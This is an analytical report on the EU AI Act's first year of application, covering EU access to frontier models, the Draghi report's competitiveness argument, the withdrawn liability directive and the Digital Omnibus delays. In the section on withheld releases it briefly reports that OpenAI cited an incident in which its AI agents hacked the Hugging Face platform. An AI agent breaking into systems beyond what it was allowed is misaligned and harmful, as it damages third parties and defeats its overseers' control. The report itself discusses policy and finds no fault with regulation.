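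Around 11 May, OpenAI offered European businesses, governments and EU bodies, including the AI Office, a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for vetted security teams (Quartz, 2026). The Commission welcomed the offer and said that access to Mythos would also be "ideal", but it did not yet know which of its departments or agencies would receive OpenAI's model (Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026)).

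Competition between developers got the EU a model within weeks, before the law could compel anyone to provide one. But OpenAI offered a tool for defending networks, on terms it chose. To judge whether a developer has assessed its risks properly, a supervisor needs other things, such as the version of the model without safeguards and the company's own test results.

Anthropic changed its position at the end of May, when Commission officials travelled to San Francisco and the company offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic had also told the EU that it needed permission from the American government, according to a CNBC report relayed in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп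 до АІ модела си Mythos*. On 12 June the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 1 July the Commission admitted that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was 156 days after the first announcement, while the British institute had published its results within six days. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version, and Bloomberg reports that the British institute didn't either.

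Access came five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, but it is unclear whether those powers were the reason. Regnier attributed the result to "constructive engagement", and Washington had eased its restrictions by then. ENISA has no role in supervising model developers, so the access was not an evaluation under the Act.

Farrell attributes much of the gap with Britain to the AI Office's limited capacity. The British institute can pay technical experts double the normal civil service salary. The AI Office offered specialists contracts renewed yearly for at most six years, and its lead scientific adviser post, advertised in late 2024, was still empty. The British institute may also have been more useful to Anthropic.

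### Was anything kept from Europeans because of the Act?

Companies and politicians often say that European rules keep AI products away from Europeans. It has happened, but the rules in question were mostly not the AI Act's:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Arrived about two months late | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone, 2024 | Arrived about five months after its American launch | Competition law |
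| Meta's multimodal Llama model, 2024 | Meta withheld it | Mainly privacy law |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A few partners got access, nearly all American | Anthropic's fear of misuse |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic suspended access | American national security controls |

Meta made its decision in July 2024, before the Act was in force and a year before any duty for models applied. Its reported concern was whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' posts. Still, this is the case people most often blame on the Act, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites it as an example of regulatory uncertainty in an environment the Act had shaped.

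It is harder to tell whether the EU's rules influenced the release of Mythos Preview. The Code mentions staged access for vetted users as a possible safeguard, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that Anthropic released the model this way. However, Anthropic restricted it everywhere, including in the United States, and gave reasons unrelated to the EU. The June suspension had an American cause, and the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* called it the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch".

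No case from the first year shows a developer delaying, changing or withholding a release in the EU because of the AI Act. Some may have done so quietly, since a company has no reason to announce that it spent three more weeks on tests. But developers had little reason to hold back a product before fines were possible, and they had other concerns. When OpenAI wrote about slowing down in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it pointed to an incident in which its agents had hacked the platform Hugging Face, and to signs that its Astra model might cross a danger threshold the company had set for itself.

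## The Draghi report and the argument that AI rules cost Europe competitiveness

No case from the first year shows the AI Act delaying a release, but its critics argue more broadly that rules like it keep Europe poor. Their main authority is Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. He wrote *The future of European competitiveness*, better known as the Draghi report, at the request of European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. It came out on 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the Act entered into force.

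### Draghi's diagnosis

Draghi starts from productivity, the value that an hour of work produces. The EU's rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell below 80%. He attributes the fall mostly to technology, because European companies missed the first wave of the internet, both as inventors and as users. Outside the main technology sectors, productivity grew by 0.6% a year in the EU and 0.8% in the United States between 2000 and 2019, and from 2013 to 2019 it grew faster in the EU. Draghi puts so much weight on AI because Europe could miss that wave too.

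Draghi gives several reasons why Europe produces so few technology companies. The EU's single market of 440 million people is still largely divided by country, so a start-up that expands from one country to the next meets new rules and taxes. Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. Draghi thinks the shortage of venture capital, which many people blame, is partly a result of these barriers, because companies that cannot easily grow across Europe have less use for the money.

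Other costs have little to do with technology policy. European companies pay two to three times the American price for electricity. In 2021 they spent about €270 billion less than American companies on research and innovation. Draghi expected that training a frontier model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. Bruegel (2024), an economic think tank in Brussels, pointed out that the EU had assigned its shared supercomputers to help AI start-ups without raising their budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. At $1 billion each, the whole budget would cover about seven training runs.

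Regulation is also a significant item on the list. Draghi counts around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies name regulatory obstacles and paperwork as their greatest challenge. However, much of this complaint is that 27 countries apply the same law in different ways. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets governments set their own rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 authorities enforcing it. The natural remedy is one rule with one enforcer, which is roughly what the AI Act provides for general-purpose models, since the AI Office supervises all their developers. The complaint applies more to high-risk systems, because national authorities do much of the supervision.

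### One sentence about the threshold

In the main volume, Draghi's account of what blocks innovation mentions the AI Act in one sentence. He cites it as an example of laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent risks that may never materialise. He writes that the Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models above a set amount of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed".

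This objection is odd because the threshold exists to catch state-of-the-art models. It would be stronger if the threshold also caught ordinary models, but that became a real concern only later, as training runs grew. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, makes the better criticism that the Act began as a technologically neutral law about uses of AI, and the thresholds were a significant shift away from that because they sort models by a single number.

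The European Commission published Draghi's detailed analysis in a second volume, where he calls the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable". He worries, however, that the two laws overlap and may contradict each other, so European companies miss out on early AI products because they can't tell what is legal. He also sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment.

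His remedies are modest by comparison. Only one of his seven proposals on computing, AI and cloud services deals with AI rules. It asks for:

- common terms for "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision;
- a quick review of the main AI laws, for example every three years;
- simpler rules, particularly for small companies;
- an end to overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR.

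The other six cover topics such as computing capacity, AI for particular industries, and the market for cloud services. None of the seven proposes repealing or postponing the AI Act.

Readers took more from the report than that. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reported that Draghi had aimed his sharpest criticism at the GDPR and the AI Act. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from a Washington think tank, used the report to argue that if the EU considers a rule too heavy for small firms, it should drop the rule for large ones too. That doesn't follow from Draghi's analysis. He complains that regulation favours large companies, often from outside the EU, because only they can afford to comply. Dropping rules for those companies too would leave them no worse placed against small European firms than before.

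### From the report to simplification

In January 2025 the Commission presented the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year plan that it describes as building on Draghi's analysis. The plan set targets for cutting administrative burden by at least 25% for companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. A work programme with several simplification initiatives followed on 11 February, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). In September, at a conference on the Draghi report's first anniversary, von der Leyen said that six simplification packages were on their way (von der Leyen and Draghi, 2025).

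It is debatable whether this was the right lesson. Karel Lannoo, who heads the Brussels think tank CEPS, says people now wrongly equate competitiveness with deregulation (Lannoo, in *The competitiveness obsession*). Draghi's own diagnosis partly supports him, since deregulation does nothing about electricity prices or the cost of computing. But Draghi did ask for simplification, led by a Commission vice-president who would check all existing EU law for overlaps.

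### The liability proposal

The work programme of February 2025 also listed 37 proposals that the Commission meant to withdraw. One was the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. These people often struggle to prove who was at fault because they cannot see how a system works.

There is little evidence that the Draghi report led to the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), which lists the withdrawn proposals, gives the reason as "No foreseeable agreement". It groups the proposals by political aim and puts the directive under democracy and values, not prosperity and competitiveness. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, gave a reason closer to the Draghi report's arguments, saying that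 the directive would have led to different rules in each country (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)).

Political opinion on the directive was also divided. The Parliament's internal market committee thought it premature and unnecessary, while Poland, which held the Council presidency, was interested in continuing work on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In the committee, the centre-right, liberal and Patriots groups rejected the proposal, and the centre-right group emphasised competitiveness and simplification (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). Some lawmakers and governments opposed the withdrawal without success (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The announcement came right after the American vice-president,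 JD Vance, criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes that this may have had some influence but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

So the competitiveness argument probably helped to end a proposal that was already stuck. The Commission published the formal withdrawal in October 2025. The duties in the AI Act did not change, but developers no longer faced possible EU rules that would have helped injured people sue them.

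### The speech of September 2025

A year after the report, Draghi (2025) reviewed the EU's response in the speech *Mario Draghi in Brussels*. The speech has more than 2,000 words, about 90 of them on the AI Act. He called the Act "another source of uncertainty" after a longer passage on the GDPR, for which he wanted "radical simplification".

He said the Act's first rules, including the ban on practices with unacceptable risk, had "landed without major complications". He also said the codes of practice, which most major developers had signed, and the Commission's guidelines from that summer had "clarified responsibilities". This mild praise covered the rules for general-purpose models. He objected to the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, and said the EU should pause it "until we better understand the drawbacks".

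Much of the reporting did not make clear that Draghi had proposed pausing only the high-risk rules. Kroet and Genovese (2025) opened their article with Draghi saying that the EU should pause its AI rules while it assessed the drawbacks. Bertuzzi (2025) specified the high-risk rules, although the headline, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*, did not. Bertuzzi also noted that the speech added weight to existing talks on a delay. Chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year pause that July. The amending law of 2026 was close to Draghi's proposal, postponing the high-risk rules but not those for general-purpose models.

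Draghi also said in the speech that enforcement should rest on assessment after the fact, "judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". The effect would depend on what counts as "demonstrated". If a developer's tests can demonstrate a risk, this is close to how the Act already works. If only actual harm counts, it would defeat the purpose of Article 55, which is to make developers find dangers before somebody exploits them. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what the model did in tests, and nobody would have wanted it to wait for actual harm.

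Draghi's remarks on investment and regulation also help explain why the EU acted on rules first. He put Europe's investment needs at nearly €1,200 billion a year, up from €800 billion a year earlier, and saw no clear path to financing them. A few pages later he said, "Regulation is where the Union can act fastest and most decisively". Postponing a duty costs the budget nothing, while cheap energy takes a decade of building and common debt needs the agreement of governments that dislike it.

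### The argument in steps

The competitiveness argument against AI rules is that they raise costs, which fall most heavily on smaller European firms, so those firms adopt AI later and Europe falls behind. Each step needs its own evidence, and the evidence differs considerably between the rules for models and the rules for high-risk systems.

### Do the rules raise costs?

AI rules must reduce Europe's competitiveness to some extent. To judge how much, Draghi relies on the GDPR. His report puts the cost of complying with it at up to €500,000 for smaller companies and €10 million for large ones. Some of the numbers behind these estimates come from 2017 surveys, taken before the GDPR applied, of what companies planned or expected to spend. A study of what companies did after it applied is more convincing. It found that European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by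 15% relative to comparable American firms, and that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%.

AI developers need data, so that is a real handicap for them, but it comes from a different law. For the AI Act itself, the Commission estimated in its 2021 proposal that a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into line, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification:

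(€6,000 + €3,000) ÷ €170,000 ≈ 5%

(€7,000 + €7,500) ÷ €170,000 ≈ 9%

That cost is noticeable but not ruinous. The estimate comes from a body defending its own proposal. It is also an average, and a small firm that has never run a formal quality system would probably pay more.

Only a rough estimate is possible for developers of frontier models. If a company hired 40 people to work solely on complying with the Code of Practice and paid each of them $400,000, near the top of the range in the leading companies' European offices, it would spend $16 million a year, or 1.6% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. The company would employ some of these people anyway, because it tests its models for its own reasons and California also requires a framework. Delays could cost more than the salaries if a rival released first, though rivals that signed the Code face the same steps.

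### Who pays?

Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they hurt small firms more. If the GDPR figures are accurate, a company with €5 million in sales that pays €500,000 spends 10% of its annual revenue on compliance, while one with €10 billion in sales that pays €10 million spends 0.1%.

This is Draghi's strongest point, and it mostly holds for high-risk systems. Companies of any size that sell such systems have to meet the requirements, although ITIF acknowledges that the Act gives small businesses lighter documentation and lower fines. The high-risk rules can also cover machines with AI inside, which adds a burden in an industry where Europe is strong. European firms hold more than half of the world market in industrial automation, according to Draghi.

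Nearly the opposite is true for general-purpose models, because the expensive duties apply to a handful of companies, most of them American, and not to small European developers.

European companies could still suffer as customers if American developers charged them more or released models in Europe later. Higher prices would be hard to trace to the Act, and the late releases on record had other causes.

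### Do firms adopt AI later because of the rules?

European companies have been slow to adopt AI. Draghi's report put the share using it at 11%, against an EU target of 75% for 2030, and in 2023 the figure was 30% for large businesses and 7% for small and medium-sized ones. These figures predate every duty in the Act. Companies may have hesitated because they expected the law, but Draghi attributes most of the gap between large and small companies to the advantages of size. Large companies can spread the fixed cost of AI over more revenue, and they have more data and more skilled managers. In the United States, too, adoption of advanced technology rises with company size.

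The surveys cited in this debate don't show how many firms would have bought an AI tool without the AI Act. The best-known figure, that 55% of small and medium-sized companies name regulation and paperwork as their greatest challenge, comes from a question about all regulation. In a Dutch study that Draghi cites, most of the regulatory cost for small firms came from sources such as labour law, taxation and sector-specific rules. Start-ups rank access to finance above regulation, and slightly larger companies rank hiring and supply problems above it.

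By 2025 adoption looked somewhat better. In his speech Draghi reported adoption of 13% to 21% among small and medium-sized firms. He also cited a European Investment Bank finding that European firms were taking up advanced technologies at close to the American pace, though from a lower base. The Act had been in force for a year by then, so it had not stopped adoption from rising, but these figures don't show whether it slowed the rise.

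Supporters of the Act argue, on the contrary, that rules build trust and so speed up adoption, a point that France, Germany and Italy partly conceded in 2023. Draghi's report mentions a survey in which almost 70% of respondents in Europe wanted governments to restrict AI to protect jobs. The survey shows that Europeans are nervous about AI, but not that conformity assessments would lead nervous buyers to buy more of it. The trust argument is plausible, but it has about as little numerical evidence behind it as the argument it answers.

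Draghi asked the EU to pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks, but the surest way to learn about those drawbacks is to apply the rules. Sandboxes could supply some of the evidence. Otherwise, when the first postponed requirements take effect in December 2027, the EU will know little more about the drawbacks than it did when he asked for the pause.

### Has Europe fallen behind because of them?

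Nobody disputes that Europe is behind. These are the figures Draghi gives in the report and the speech:

| Measure | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large foundation models produced, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $68 billion | $15 billion | $8 billion |
| Share of global funding for top AI start-ups | 61% | 17% | 6% |
| Share of all venture capital raised worldwide | 52% | 40% | 5% |
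| Research institutions in the world's top 50, by papers in leading journals | 21 | 15 | 3 |

The timing weakens the case for blaming the AI Act, because most of Europe's weakness in AI developed before the Act's duties for models began in August 2025. The productivity gap opened in the mid-1990s, two decades before the GDPR. By the time the report came out, American developers had built 73% of the foundation models produced since 2017.

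A shortage of capital fits the pattern better. The EU attracted about an eighth as much venture capital for AI as the United States and produced about a thirteenth as many models. These measures are crude and cover different years, and they don't separate cause from effect, since investors might have stayed away because they expected heavy regulation. The strongest version of the argument that fits the dates is that the EU's reputation, acquired with the GDPR and a hundred other laws of which the AI Act is only the latest, deterred investors. Draghi leans towards market fragmentation as the main reason for the lack of capital, and Mistral's chief executive was also more worried about fragmentation than about the Act.

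People still argue that AI rules have cost Europe competitiveness. In March 2026, *America and Europe have taken different routes on trying to 'control AI'* (Cassidy, 2026) compared the two, called the results "stark" and recalled Draghi's warning of a "slow agony". But the United States and the EU also differ in energy prices, capital markets, universities and the size of their home markets, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap comes from AI rules. Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies under different rules, such as European firms just above and just below the threshold for the high-risk requirements. The EU has delayed those requirements, so that comparison is not yet possible.

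## The request for a two-year pause and the Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and its requirements for high-risk systems, due a year later. Their open letter, "Stop the Clock", is on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business network led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The executives cited Draghi on competitiveness and complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules. They also pointed out that the Code of Practice, which was meant to explain the duties for models, was still unpublished a month before those duties began.

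Reports disagree on the number of signatories. The Financial Times counted 44 companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), while Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* gives 49 business leaders. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* largely settles the question. It has 50 names, 46 of them companies and four associations or networks. Others joined later, and the initiative's website now shows 58 names, including six associations or networks. So "more than 40 companies" is right, and most of the other figures probably differ because of when reporters counted and whether they included associations.

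Most of the signatories, including Airbus, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the sugar producer Südzucker, use AI or build it into products but don't train large models. That made the letter more awkward for the Commission than earlier complaints. Until then, the lobbying against the Act had come mainly from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

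Mistral was the exception, since it does train large models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter, and within weeks the company also signed the Code. The two signatures are compatible, because a company can prefer a delay and still choose the easiest way to comply if it doesn't get one. One of the signatories' main complaints was also that the Code hadn't been published, and the Commission published it a week after the letter.

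### "There is no stop the clock"

The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", IAPP reported. He was referring to the legal deadlines, which the Commission can't waive by itself because only the Parliament and the Council can amend the Act.

Despite its refusal, the Commission had not ruled out every delay. In June it had said it was open to a pause if compliance tools were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had promised to decide by the end of August whether to postpone parts of the Act. Another spokesperson said that all options remained open for the simplification package planned for the end of the year. Regnier himself told Kroet, for *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow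 down on AI Act*, that officials and governments were considering implementing the Code at the end of 2025. Google and other companies had asked for such a grace period.

The executives' letter publicly supported a pause that governments were already discussing and that the Commission had not ruled out. Poland had raised the idea at a meeting of ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic had asked for at least two years. According to Pinsent Masons, the Polish government modelled its proposal on the EU's recent treatment of its sustainability laws, where lawmakers had postponed duties they had already adopted.

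On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needed to work. His worry is reasonable, because companies that have seen one deadline move have less reason to prepare for the next.

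### What had changed by November

On 19 November 2025, less than five months after Regnier's refusal, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The main reason it gave in its proposal to the Parliament and the Council of the EU was that the technical standards were late.

This part of the Act relies heavily on standards. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must examine its training data for bias, but the Act does not specify which groups to compare or how large a difference is too large. European standardisation bodies are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows their harmonised standards gets a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator who thinks the product breaks the law has to show why. Without the standards, the company must guess what the regulator will accept, and may have to redo the work once the standards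 are published.

The other problem was that several national appointments were late. Each member state has to name authorities to supervise high-risk systems, and some products need a certificate from an outside testing body that an authority has approved. The Commission didn't say how many countries were behind or how much the delay would cost, which makes its argument harder to check.

In September Draghi had called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission had collected 513 responses to a call for evidence on digital simplification, heard from 106 smaller companies through a separate panel, and discussed the plan with governments in June and September. It reported broad support for applying the digital rules more simply, with some disagreement about particular measures.

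By November the situation the executives had complained about in July had changed, because the model rules had applied since 2 August and the Code had been published. In its proposal, the Commission described the rules as "already applicable" and suggested no change to their dates.

### From the leaked draft to the published law

A draft had leaked in early November. According to Foo's *Big Tech may win reprieve as EU mulls easing AI rules*, a Reuters report, the Commission planned a one-year grace period in which authorities could not impose penalties until 2 August 2027. CMS's *LEAKED* (2025), a law firm's summary, shows that the grace period applied only to Article 50(2), which requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form, and only to generative systems already on the market. Neither account mentions a postponement of the high-risk requirements, which became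 the main element of the published proposal. Either the Commission had not yet settled on it or both accounts left it out.

The grace period for marking then got shorter. The leaked draft offered a year, and the Commission's proposal offered about six months, until 2 February 2027. The Council accepted that date, but the Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. The two institutions settled on 2 December 2026, which gave existing systems four months.

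The institutions agreed on the latest dates the high-risk rules could start. A line-by-line comparison that negotiators for the Parliament and the Council of the EU prepared on 8 May 2026 has the same final dates in every column. The institutions disagreed about whether the rules could start earlier if the standards were ready, and about products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The package nearly failed in April because of the dispute over products.

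These products already have their own safety laws, which the Act lists in an annex. Manufacturers covered by a law in Section A of the annex must comply with both that law and the AI Act. For products covered by Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU later writes similar requirements into the product laws. The Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. For many manufacturers, this would have been a bigger change than any delay, because it would have permanently removed their products from most of the Act.

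Talks stalled on this in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. European Business Magazine's *Europe’s Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels* reported that, shortly before talks resumed, the heads of ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint article in several newspapers asking for a simpler Act. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May that moved only machinery to Section B. For the other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act requirements can be dropped because a product law already gives equal or better protection.

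If the amendment had not been in force by 2 August 2026, the requirements for listed high-risk systems would have started to apply without the standards in place. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June, according to the preamble and notes of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The text was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

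These are the dates before and after:

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Date in the amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
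| Marking AI-generated content, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | 2 August 2025 |
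| Commission's powers over providers of models | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change | 2 August 2027 |

The executives had asked for a two-year pause on all the rules. The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for listed high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, but it did not delay the rules for general-purpose AI models.

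### A date tied to standards, or a fixed date

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start when companies had the means to comply. It would have issued a decision confirming that standards or other support were available, and a countdown would have followed. For listed systems the rule was:

start date = the earlier of (Commission's decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that the support was ready, the rules would have started on 1 April 2027, eight months earlier than they now will. Confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the final date would have come first. For regulated products, the countdown was 12 months and the final date was 2 August 2028, so confirmation would have mattered only before 2 August 2027.

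In principle, the Commission's plan to tie the start of the rules to the arrival of the standards was the better match for the stated problem, which was that companies needed more time because the standards were late. But a company planning a product would have learned the start date only six or twelve months ahead. Two of the Parliament's committees rejected the mechanism for that reason on 18 March 2026, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. The plan would also have given industry an incentive to delay, because industry experts do much of the work of writing European standards, and slow work would have meant later rules for their employers.

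The final law has fixed dates, which are simpler and which nobody can push back by being slow. But the rules for listed systems will wait until December 2027 even if the standards are finished long before. A more worrying possibility is that the standards will still be missing in the autumn of 2027, which would give companies the same argument for delay they had in 2025. The lawmakers evidently saw this coming, since in one recital they tell the Commission to have the support in place in good time "to avoid further delays".

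### The delay lasts longer than the dates suggest

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules don't apply to a system sold before they start unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The only general exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

The amendment makes this exemption easier to use. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that lawfully sells a single unit of a model before the start date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

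A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without ever complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Under the old dates, the tool would have had to comply from its first day. The delay weakens the law more than a simple postponement would, because products released during those sixteen months may be permanently exempt. How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their products. AI software changes quickly, and a significant update ends the exemption, but machines and medical equipment can stay the same for a decade.

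General-purpose models have no such escape, because the older ones must comply by August 2027 whether or not their developers change them.

### What the law tightened

The Omnibus was a simplification law, but some of its provisions are stricter than the Act it amended and directly affect the large developers.

Lawmakers added the new bans, which were not in the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to sell or use AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The second condition extends the ban beyond specialised "nudification" apps to any general image generator with weak filters.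 The recitals mention training a model to refuse, filtering its output and watching for abuse as possible safeguards. Companies that break either ban can face the Act's highest fines.

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. This includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as products. The Office is also solely responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for some areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts.

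For these systems, the published text of the European Union's amendment gives the AI Office powers it does not have under the Act's articles on models. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can demand that a company keep its data. To force a company to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover, that comes to:

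€10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1.4 million a day

Unlike the penalties, the right of entry applies only to premises in the EU, and the leading developers do most of their research elsewhere. An inspection of a European sales office is unlikely to turn up the results of a safety test in San Francisco.

The Commission estimated that the office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The other 38 would be new posts, but the law requires only that the office have "adequate resources". The office already struggles to hire specialists for its work on models, and it is now also responsible for products built on those models.

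However, one change weakened the Commission's powers over models. The Omnibus removed its power to give a code of practice general validity, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. The loss is probably small, because the Commission had never used the power and can still write common rules if a code proves inadequate. But the Commission gave up one way to put pressure on companies like Meta that refused to sign.

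### Why the high-risk rules moved

The official explanation for the delay is that the standards were not ready. This is consistent with the delay's scope, which covers the part of the Act that depends most on standards and national authorities. The Commission had also already said in June 2025 that it might pause the law if the tools were late.

Missing standards don't explain the whole delay. If they were the only problem, lawmakers could have let the rules apply once the standards arrived, using a mechanism the Commission had proposed. The evidence was also thin. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no real alternatives to compare. But a 16-month delay to protections in hiring and credit is hard to call technical, and there were alternatives, such as a shorter delay or a delay only for systems that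 need an outside certificate.

Competitiveness was part of the motive. The European Commission began its explanation of the proposal with competitiveness, and its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the deal of 7 May as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". But the expected gain was small. The Commission estimated possible savings in administrative costs of €297 million to €433 million, less than one euro per person in the EU. Businesses might gain more from faster innovation, but the Commission did not estimate how much. Competitiveness explains why the EU was inclined to simplify its rules and why the package includes relief unrelated to late standards, such as lighter paperwork for companies with a few hundred employees, but not why some rules were delayed and others were not.

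Critics tend to attribute the delays to lobbying. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that the Commission was putting fundamental rights at risk "in favour of Big Tech's corporate interests". Large American companies lobbied both directly and through trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and the American government also applied pressure. But the outcome mostly didn't match what those companies wanted. Their extra time to comply with the rules on marking content fell from a year to four months, the AI Office gained new powers over their products, and the duties for their models stayed on schedule. European manufacturers did better, because most of the Act no longer applies to machinery.

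The order of events is also a reason not to give the July letter too much credit for the delay. Poland and the Czech Republic had asked for one a month earlier, and the Commission had already said it was open to the idea. I can't fully separate the causes using the public record, because governments listen to their companies and few of those conversations are public.

Late standards best explain which rules moved, and the worry about competitiveness explains why so few governments resisted.

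### Why the model rules kept their dates

In July 2025 the executives explicitly asked for a delay to the rules for models, and Google and others wanted a grace period for the Code. These efforts seem to have ended after that. The negotiators' comparison of May 2026 lists every change that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council wanted to make to the articles on dates, and none of them affects the rules for models. If the executives had succeeded, the duties would have started in August 2027, and the AI Office could not have sent formal requests for information in August 2026.

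The simplest explanation is that these rules were already in force. Withdrawing a duty that companies have begun to meet is more awkward than postponing one they haven't, and it punishes those who prepared. But being in force did not protect every part of the Act. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, and the Omnibus reduced this to a duty to "support" their learning, with no required level. The reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore wrong to say that nothing already in force "was rolled back".

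The duties for models applied from August 2025, but when the Commission made its proposal, its power to fine anyone for breaching them was still nine months away. It could have left the duties alone and postponed the fines, as the leaked draft did for the marking of content. So the start date explains why nobody suspended the duties, but not why the fines stayed on schedule.

The number of companies affected mattered as well. The heavier duties for models fall on a handful of companies, while the high-risk rules reach employers' software suppliers, banks and makers of medical devices in every member state. European industry concentrated on the high-risk rules, where its costs were, and in the spring of 2026 the talks broke down over product laws, not models. But the few companies with the heavier model duties include some of the richest in the world, and their small number alone would not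 have stopped them from getting a delay.

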